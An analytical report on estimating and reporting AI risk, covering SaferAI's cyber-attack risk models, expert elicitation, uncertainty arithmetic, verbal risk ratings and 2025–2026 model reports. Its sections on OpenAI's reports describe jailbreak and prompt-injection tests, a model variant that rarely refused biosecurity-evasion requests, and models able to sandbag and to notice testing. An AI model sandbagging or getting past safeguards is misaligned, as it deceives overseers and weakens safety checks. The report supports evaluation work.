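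### Nine models of cyber attack

The SaferAI team built nine risk models, each for one kind of attack. It graded attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC), from amateurs at OC1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at OC5.

| Attack | Attacker | Mean annual harm with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting invoice payments through phishing | Amateur (OC1) | Higher (largest relative increase) |
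| Extortion with data stolen using bought passwords | Very small group (OC2) | Higher |
| Stealing login details to sell | Very small group (OC2) | Higher |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Higher |
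| Sabotage of a major power company | Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top state unit (OC5) | Lower |

Each model has three levels of AI capability, defined by two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. At the baseline level, AI gives attackers no useful help. The "state of the art" level represents the best scores in October 2025, when the team ran its simulations (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench). At the "saturated" level, AI can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. The "state of the art" level predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so its results do not describe current AI systems.

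#### Collecting the estimates

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI affects the factors in the model of ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had 50 judgments to make, covering ten factors at five levels of task difficulty. For each one, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the probability that the truth lay between them, and reasons. The experts then discussed their differences online and revised their answers separately. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from one another without forcing them to agree.

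The process takes weeks or months, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight models. The team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans also estimated much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the language model that supplies the estimates is the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated.

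#### Combining the estimates

The team combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values many times and recording the results. A computer first turns each expert's guesses and range into a probability distribution. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them to get an annual harm. For the ransomware model, 100,000 such draws from the simulated experts gave these results:

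| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, state of the art | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per attacker, state of the art | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance of success, state of the art | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total annual harm, state of the art | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Total annual harm, saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

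The upper end of the range for state-of-the-art AI is about 200 times the lower end. When the researchers compared means, they found an increase with AI. A reader could miss this increase by looking only at the central figures, which are $102 million without AI and $103 million with it. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a product of best guesses and the second is the peak of a simulated distribution.

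A related problem affects the two attacks whose estimated risk fell with AI. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of 2025 would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, which is a real reason for a decrease. But part of the decrease came from how they expressed their uncertainty. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which removed some of the very high values and so lowered the mean.

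#### Where the uncertainty comes from

The team calculated Borgonovo's delta indices, which measure how much the distribution of total harm changes when one factor's value is known. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty; the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage contributed similar amounts. Better tests of AI capability would mainly narrow the estimate of the chance of success, so on their own they would leave most of the uncertainty in total harm.

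The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Some of their simplifications probably overstate the harm, such as assuming that attackers can get around a developer's safeguards and leaving out defenders' use of AI. Others probably understate it, such as relying on cautious simulated experts and not estimating rare, extremely costly attacks separately. The data are also limited, because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Adding the nine totals does not give a figure for all cybercrime, and the method can't account for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

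### What a best estimate leaves out

A simpler invented case shows how uncertainty grows when an analyst multiplies factors. Suppose the best estimates for some attack are 100 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success. Each estimate has a 90% range that extends a factor of 10 in either direction, so the range for attempts runs from 10 to 1,000. Also suppose the errors are independent and each factor is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve.

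The product of the three medians is $1 million a year. Multiplying the three low ends and the three high ends gives a range of $1,000 to $1 billion, which is too wide because three independent estimates will rarely all be far too low or all be far too high. On a logarithmic scale the variances add, so the spread of the product is √3 times the spread of one factor. The 90% range therefore extends by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, in either direction, from about $19,000 to $54 million.

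The mean is much higher than the median. On the logarithmic scale, each factor has a standard deviation of ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40, and the product has a standard deviation of 1.40 × √3, or about 2.42. The mean of a lognormal quantity is the median multiplied by exp(*σ*²/2), where *σ* is the quantity's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. Here the multiplier is exp(2.42²/2), or about 19, so the mean harm is $19 million a year. The true figure is probably far smaller, with only about an 11% chance of exceeding the mean, but a few very bad possibilities raise the mean.

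A report that gives only a "best estimate" of $1 million therefore leaves out most of what a regulator needs. If the regulator would tolerate $10 million a year, $1 million looks safe, yet the mean is above the limit and there is a 17% chance that the true value is too. "Best estimate" is also ambiguous. Three analysts could truthfully report different figures from the same calculation: the mode (the most probable value) of about $2,800, the median of $1 million, or the mean of $19 million. The SaferAI team notes that experts asked for a best guess tend to give the mode. In the team's results, the human experts' mean lay above the 75th percentile of their distribution.

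The example also shows why no single factor dominated the cyber models. If the analyst learned one of the three factors exactly, the remaining uncertainty would still be a factor of 10^√2, or about 26, in either direction.

#### When errors go together

Independence is often the weakest assumption. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models assume it, although it is "rarely justified". A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection, so an analyst who underestimates it on one step is likely to underestimate it on the other. In the three-factor example, if every pair of factors has the same correlation *ρ* on the logarithmic scale, the variance of the product grows by a factor of 1 + 2*ρ*:

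| Correlation | 90% range of annual harm | Mean | Chance of exceeding $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $19,000 to $54 million | $19 million | 17% |
| 0.5 | $3,600 to $280 million | $360 million | 25% |
| 1 | $1,000 to $1 billion | $6.8 billion | 29% |

The median is $1 million in every row, so a report that gave only the median would show no effect. The means in the lower rows depend on extreme combinations, and the last one is too high to take literally because it includes cases where the chance of success exceeds 100%. Negative correlation would narrow the range, for example if attackers who choose richer victims make fewer attempts.

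The cyber models allow for some correlation. All the estimates depend on a benchmark score, which captures part of what the steps have in common, and the models draw every factor from one expert at a time, which preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism. This seems to have had little effect on the published ransomware result, in which the upper end of the range for total recovery costs is about 225 times the lower end. If the ranges for attackers, attempts, success and recovery costs were lognormal, that ratio would be about 200 if the four were independent and nearly 30,000 if they were perfectly correlated.

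Analysts can model correlation directly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas for this purpose. Copulas are functions that join separate distributions with a chosen form of dependence. But analysts then have to estimate a correlation for each pair of factors, which means 10 estimates for five factors and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues consider this a strong argument for keeping models small. A report could instead give the results for no correlation and for a plausibly high correlation, as the table does.

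### When experts disagree

Averaging can produce a number that no expert believes. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a small group could carry out some attack within a year using a new model. Five answer 1% and five answer 50%. The average is about 25%. Another common method, which averages the logarithms of the odds, gives about 9%. Neither figure shows that the experts are split into two camps. Resolving their disagreement takes evidence on the point in dispute, whichever averaging method is used.

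Averaging experts' answers before multiplying them causes another error. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 weak attackers, each with a 0.1% chance of success in a year, and another expects 10 strong attackers, each with a 10% chance. Both expect one successful attack a year. If an analyst averages the number of attackers (505) and the chance of success (5.05%) and then multiplies the two, the result is about 25 successful attacks. The SaferAI team avoided this by keeping each expert's answers together until after the multiplication. If the experts fall into separate camps, this method also keeps the camps as separate peaks in the final distribution, but readers will see those peaks only if the report shows the whole distribution rather than a central value and two percentiles.

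The most informative display is a chart with one line per expert, showing their best guess and range, with the pooled result underneath. If each expert keeps the same anonymous label across charts, readers can see whether the expert with the highest estimate of the number of attackers also had the highest estimate of damage. Nine experts fit easily on one page. The report should also give the main reason for each camp's estimates and state how many experts the researchers invited and how many took part, since those who accept may differ from those who decline.

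Individual ranges also need careful interpretation, because people express doubt differently. When experts share the same information, someone who disagrees with the group has reason to be less sure and give a wider range. The SaferAI team checked whether experts did this by correlating each expert's distance from the group average with the width of their ranges. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the others and some hardly did. One expert also gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Publishing individual answers lets readers see such mistakes, which a pooled figure would hide.

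Risk models can disagree with each other, just as people can. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophes that have not happened, so any weights would be a matter of judgment.

### "Very low" and "cannot rule out"

Developers often state their conclusions about risk in words. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage (harmful actions the model takes on its own) "very low but not negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated its "alignment risk" as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that Claude Fable 5 had received the same rating and reported no new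 concerning properties in Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* says that Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

Opus 4.6 is one of those earlier models, so "very low" appears to cover both its level of risk and a higher one. The comparisons help because they show a rise that the rating alone would not. But readers can't tell from them whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold, or how much further it could rise before "very low" became "low". The phrase also doesn't separate the chance of harm from its size. A one-in-100 chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-100,000 chance might both sound "very low", but they require very different safeguards.

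A short verdict also does not show how much evidence supports it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for that model is stronger than the evidence supports. Anthropic had relied on its earlier assessment of Mythos Preview because Opus 4.8 was no more advanced. The essay also argues that the behavioural tests may not measure the right thing, since a model may notice that it is being tested and the models that grade it are very similar to it. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. A reader could accept all these criticisms and still think the risk is very low, but with less confidence.

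OpenAI's statements about Astra combine likelihood and confidence in another way. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", citing internal tests and expert assessments. "Critical" is a capability threshold in the company's safety framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said "We now believe Astra meets" it. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated, without "believe", that the model meets the threshold.

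The change in wording reflects more testing, but readers can't tell how OpenAI's estimate changed. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 5% or a 60% chance that Astra had the capability. The phrase is more useful as a trigger for action, because it puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model is safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI, without waiting until it was sure, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The rule would be clearer if OpenAI stated how improbable a capability must be to count as ruled out.

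#### Scales from climate science and intelligence

Climate assessment and intelligence analysis, two fields with long experience of uncertain judgments, assign numerical values to words that express probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a standard scale for its authors. US intelligence agencies follow a scale set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

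| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

The same word means different things on the IPCC and US likelihood scales, so a developer that uses either scale should print it in the report. Both systems also treat confidence as separate from likelihood, so an analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or low confidence in an estimate of 50%. The IPCC rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. The US directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

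*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* recommends a similar separation. It suggests giving a range of probabilities, such as 25% to 50%, and then rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Assessors may have little data even when they are careful and open, so a weak rating is not a criticism of them.

OpenAI's first statement could have read, with invented figures: "Astra is likely (55–80%) to meet the Critical threshold. Our confidence is low, because this judgment rests on a few days of internal tests." After more testing, the company could have raised the probability, its confidence or both, and readers would have known which had changed.

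These scales work less well for the probability of a catastrophe. The lowest step is 0–1% on the IPCC's full scale and 1–5% on the US scale. A 1% annual chance of a disaster that kills thousands of people is a large risk, so a developer would need finer steps below 1%, such as one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

### The objection of false precision

Critics of numerical risk estimates object that they imply more knowledge than anyone has. For example, the cyber paper's results table gives the upper end of annual ransomware harm as $1,748,881,431.3670, to a hundredth of a cent, although the quantity is uncertain by a factor of about 14 in either direction. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that a more detailed model could create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, because its output depends heavily on assumptions with little support.

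Rounding an estimate to "roughly $10 million to $2 billion" removes precision that the simulation can't support, but it doesn't fix poor inputs. Verbal ratings have the same poor inputs and make them harder to see, and this vagueness may even suit a developer. A developer that rates a risk "very low" and releases the model has still judged that the expected harm is acceptable, even if it never wrote down the probability. Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. An analyst can multiply a 2% chance by a 10% chance, but there is no agreed way to multiply "low" by "moderate".

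The SaferAI team's main argument for publishing numbers is that experts can then pinpoint where they disagree. Someone who thinks $102 million is far too high can dispute the 10 gangs, the 200 attempts or the 6.4%, whereas a rating of "moderate risk" gives them no specific figure to dispute.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody can check the total. A model of flood damage can be compared with past floods, but there is no such record for the AI catastrophes that matter most, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Partial checks are possible for ordinary crime. The SaferAI team took the ransom income implied by its baseline, scaled it up to all ransomware criminals, and got about $600 million a year. An outside estimate for 2024 was $813 million. The comparison rests on rough assumptions about how many criminals there are and how they share the income, but it would have exposed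 a hundredfold error.

Risk models can be useful even when their estimates of total risk are unreliable. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of annual damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. A developer could use that agreement to choose between safeguards, but it would not tell a regulator whether the total risk is tolerable. Regulators should be especially careful with models that cover only a few scenarios, since these tend to underestimate the total risk.

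The amount of evidence should determine the form of the estimate. If incident records and relevant tests exist, a developer can give a distribution for each input and a rounded range for the total. If the total rests almost entirely on judgment, the developer can report each expert's range, with a separate rating of how much knowledge supports it. If experts can't agree even on the order of magnitude, the developer should report that disagreement instead of replacing it with a single reassuring word such as "low".

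## What developers publish now

Model reports differ greatly in how much information they include about the uncertainty behind a score. In the most careful comparison, Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

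### Three model reports from spring 2025

STREAM has 28 criteria, such as whether a developer states how many questions a test has. At most 23 apply to any one test, because a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by a model. Reed and colleagues marked each applicable criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. They gave credit for details withheld for security reasons if an outside party had attested to them.

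For most tests, two of the three researchers graded independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to resolve disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first grading of the Gemini report because they lacked time. The group sent its judgments to the three companies and considered their objections before settling the grades.

Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully, and missed the other seven entirely. These totals count a criterion if any one report met it, and each report met far fewer for any single test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

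All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results but no human expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no labelled confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues compared Google DeepMind's results with expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of its six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

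No company met the criteria of giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, or stating which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or plans. With only 33 questions, a score near 50% would have a 95% interval from about 34% to 66%.

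Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" internally, but readers couldn't tell what combination of scores would have led either company to a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that the developer publish an indicative set of worrying results in advance, which it could revise later.

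These grades probably overstate how well the industry as a whole was reporting in 2025. Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports, and some other companies had published no report for their main model. The researchers had also helped write STREAM, so they understood its criteria but had an interest in promoting it. STREAM came out after the three reports, so leaving out a detail did not break a commitment to follow it. The researchers had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, but they did not grade earlier ones to check.

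### Missing settings in published scores

*Evaluation Cards* covers far more results in less depth. By June 2026, its database held about 102,000 scores from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Most of these scores measure general abilities, not dangerous ones. The researchers checked whether each record included the few settings needed to rerun the test: the temperature and maximum answer length and, for agents, the harness, test plan and limits.

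| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one of these settings missing | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure |
| Maximum answer length missing | 95.6% |
| Temperature missing | 93.9% |
| Test plan and limits missing, for agent benchmarks | 100% |
| Documentation for the median benchmark | 10.7% complete, or about 3 of 28 items |
| Results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |

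No benchmark's record had a link to a plan registered before the test.

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database held results from both the developer and an outside party. The outside parties' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records included none. Developers' settings are therefore hard to find in the combined public record, but developers may have published some elsewhere, for instance in a PDF, that the database failed to capture.

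Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of them. This threshold ignores statistical uncertainty. If two organisations each ran the same 100 questions once on the same model, with the within-question variance of 1/6 from Miller's example, their scores would differ by more than five points almost 40% of the time by chance. With 1,000 questions, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be noise, and the missing settings make it hard to tell which.

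Even a benchmark's name can be too vague to show which questions a model was tested on. *Evaluation Cards* traces one claim, that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, to a single group of advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. A reader could easily mistake the figure for a score on the whole benchmark.

Only 0.8% of safety benchmark results came solely from developers, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmark results. The low figure for safety benchmarks is less reassuring for cyberattacks and automated AI research, because tests of those abilities often use agents.

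Academic researchers leave out uncertainty too. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* found that 21 of 28 sets of hiring results were point estimates alone, and that three more gave a measure of variability for only some of their results.

### OpenAI's reports from autumn 2026

OpenAI's newest reports contain some of what was missing in 2025. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on 17 November. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several of the biology tests. SecureBio also tested the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before release and published its findings in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

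The table gives an example of each kind of information that readers need, drawn from selected tests rather than a survey. It covers only OpenAI's models, so it can't show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind now reports more or less.

| Information | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Biology forecasting test for GPT-6.2: 21 experimental results from seven academics | Results from one academic may resemble each other |
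| Labelled interval | Fixed jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra: 95% confidence intervals | How the model would handle new kinds of attack |
| Alternative conditions | SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched off | How easily an attacker could get past the safeguards |
| Breakdown | Adaptive jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra: results by number of attempts | Whether real attackers are better than the simulated ones |
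| Unfavourable finding | SecureBio's discovery that one variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused | Whether the correction works on new requests |

#### Tests of safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cyberattacks, and measured how often the model refused. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that had not contributed to the training data. The results are therefore better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than results from a test made entirely of familiar ones.

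OpenAI warns that the prompts were designed to make earlier models fail. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates Astra's improvement over those models, and the confidence intervals don't correct for this.

In a harder test, attackers could read the model's answers and change their approach. OpenAI reports how often the model gave no unsafe help across *n* attempts, for different values of *n*.

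OpenAI reports an average result per query for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. The improvement is still large, since by the same calculation the older figure gives a 98% chance in 100 attempts.

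OpenAI also reports that Astra did worse in one category of image tests, hateful content, and calls the decline "not statistically significant". That is reassuring only if the confidence interval for the change excludes a large decline.

The GPT-6 Astra report has a dated change log. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The log entry gives this reason but neither the old nor the new scores, so it doesn't show how much the error changed them. Earlier that month, OpenAI had added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The report also includes evaluations by two independent evaluators, the UK's AISI and Apollo Research.

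#### Biology tests

In the GPT-6.2 report, OpenAI sorts its biology tests into three groups: those used to assess its "High" capability threshold, those used for the more serious "Critical" threshold, and those included only for information. This helps readers see which results bear on the release decision, which they often had to guess in 2025.

OpenAI has also changed the format of its virology test, so readers can't use the scores to measure progress since o3. OpenAI tested o3 on the easier single-answer version. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists a "multi-select" version among its eight biological and chemical tests.

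Some of the newest tests are very small. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results from seven academics, and because the results are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. If answers were marked right or wrong and the model got 14 of 21 right, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 45% to 83%, and similarities between one academic's experiments could widen it further. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which is fair given its size.

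In EUREKA-Bench, another exploratory test, the model has to invent computational methods for biology. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy separately from its novelty. A combined score could be the same for a new method that fails and a familiar one that works. In a third test, by Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Success on three organisms would show that the model can do such work, but would give little idea of how often it would succeed with others.

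Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* summarises the biology results as a slight decline on the tests for the High threshold and a small net gain on those for Critical. SecureBio also found mixed changes and no clear jump in ability. The agreement is useful because SecureBio ran its own benchmarks. Its tests included a "railfree" variant without biological safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain the lack of a jump.

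Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to exclude. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and Mowshowitz worries that such a model might hold back. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when instructed to. This doesn't show that either model sandbagged unprompted, but confidence intervals don't account for that possibility.

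#### A finding that changed the model

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One of its benchmarks includes requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI's usual safeguards are the model's own refusals and separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused, unlike comparable versions of earlier models.

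OpenAI supplied updated variants on 6 November, and the one with the classifiers off refused every request in the benchmark. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. If SecureBio had tested only those, it would have missed the weakness in the model's own refusals, which would have left little to stop an attacker who got past the classifiers.

Publishing this sequence is good practice because readers can see the problem as well as the final result. The perfect score on the second attempt is weaker evidence than it would have been on the first, because OpenAI already knew which behaviour had failed. Requests written after the correction would test it better. SecureBio delivered its final report a week after receiving the new variants, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

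#### Cyber tests

OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The article does not give the number of attempts or the number of flaws, and the strength of the comparison depends on both.

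All three percentages are consistent with 200 attempts per model. If that guess is right and the attempts were independent, the 95% Wilson intervals would be about 47–60% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 44–57% for Sol and 25–38% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol would both clearly improve on GPT-6 Astra, but it would be uncertain which of the two is better. Establishing a three-point difference between them would take about 2,100 independent attempts per model.

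But repeated attempts on the same flaw are unlikely to be independent. If the 200 attempts were ten on each of 20 flaws, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same flaw, the standard error would more than double, and the interval for the 22-point improvement would run from about zero to 44 points. Comparing the models flaw by flaw would probably narrow that interval. The same percentage could therefore be strong or weak evidence, and readers could tell which if developers reported the number of flaws and the number of attempts on each.

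Infobae also reports on an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, in which GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. No model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target. If the 15 were a random sample of similar challenges, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share these models could solve would be about 18%.

### Claims at launch

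Launch announcements also cite general benchmarks as evidence, sometimes in surprisingly good detail. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts, which is the pass^k statistic with *k* = 5.

OpenAI also claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable scored 50% on its 113 tasks, including the other nine would change its score by at most 3.7 points, which is too little to erase the lead.

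Sampling error is a larger concern. If the variance matched Miller's example of a paired comparison and there were no noise between runs, a test would need about 290 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point difference. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, with Fable at its maximum and Astra below its own. This makes Astra's lead more impressive, but it probably also enlarges the cost advantage that OpenAI advertised.

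PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on legal and tax benchmarks, but not how large its lead was or whether chance could explain it.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it said the model's cyber and biology safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1 and blocked fewer harmless requests, according to Goel's summary in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. A claim of equal robustness needs a stated margin. For example, if two hypothetical models each stopped 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would extend almost 0.9 percentage points either way, so the new model's failure rate could be nearly double the old one's.

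## What developers and assessing bodies stand to gain and lose

Many of the gaps in model reports are probably oversights. Companies write the reports to meet release dates, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. But honest mistakes should make a model look better about as often as they make it look worse, whereas a developer's financial interest favors errors in one direction, which depends on the test.

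| Test | Result that helps the developer | Choices that push towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful ability, such as coding | High score | A harness built for the model, many tries, outdated scores for rivals |
| Dangerous ability, such as work on pathogens | Low score | Safeguards left on, little effort at elicitation |
| Strength of safeguards | High refusal rate | Familiar attacks, one attempt at each |
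| Hacking, which is both useful and dangerous | Depends on the reader | Any of the above |

Developers have already made some of these choices. McCaslin and colleagues cite reports that gave results only for models with safeguards on, and companies that compared their new models with competitors' outdated scores.

Results that go against the developer's interest are more credible than reassuring scores, which need stronger evidence. A developer that says its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold invites restrictions, so it has little reason to exaggerate unless it hopes to advertise the model's power.

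### When to hold a model back

Even with an unbiased estimate, a developer and a regulator can reach opposite decisions. Let *p* be the probability that a new model is dangerous. Holding back a safe model costs *C*, in lost sales and lost ground to rivals. Releasing a dangerous model costs *L* more than holding it back would have. The expected cost of a wrong release is *pL*, and the expected cost of a needless delay is (1 − *p*)*C*. Withholding is the better choice when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

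withhold if *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose the developer and the public each lose 1 unit if a safe model is delayed. The developer would lose 4 units from releasing a dangerous model, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it would withhold a model only if the probability of danger were above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The public would lose 99 units, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so a regulator acting for the public would withhold the model above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If both put the probability at 5%, the developer would release the model and the regulator would withhold it. They would disagree at any probability between 1% and 20%, even with the same evidence.

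Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that choosing a policy under such uncertainty requires values as well as knowledge. His example is a patient at risk of an illness who can have aggressive treatment or wait under observation. The right choice depends on how likely the illness is and how bad it is compared with the treatment's side effects.

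The two thresholds also call for different amounts of testing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and each of several independent tests catches a dangerous model half the time and never flags a safe one. The probability of danger falls to 20% after two clean results and 11% after three. Stopping after three is reasonable given the developer's own costs, but it takes seven clean results to get below the regulator's 1%.

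#### Who pays for the worst cases

A company can lose only what it owns, so its losses stop growing once the harm exceeds its assets. In the earlier invented example of three uncertain factors, the median harm from an attack was $1 million a year and the mean was $19 million. A small developer that was liable for all of this harm but had only $10 million would have an expected loss of about $3 million a year.

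If the factors have a correlation of 0.5, the median harm stays at $1 million but the mean rises to about $360 million. The developer's expected loss rises only to about $3.6 million. The upper tail therefore matters far more to the public than to the company. A developer with such limited liability has almost no financial reason to pay for a study of the correlation or to report the 95th percentile next to its best estimate.

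### The best of many attempts

A developer can publish a misleading score by running a test many times and reporting the best result, even if it makes no mistake in the test. Suppose it has ten variants of a model, each with a true level of 60%, and tests each on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is 4.9 points. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above the true level, so the chance that all ten are is 0.933^10, or about 50%. On average, the best of the ten scores is about 1.5 standard errors too high, or 67.5%.

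| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score | Average best score | How often its 95% interval contains the true level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors | 67.5% | 78% |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors | 70% | 50% |
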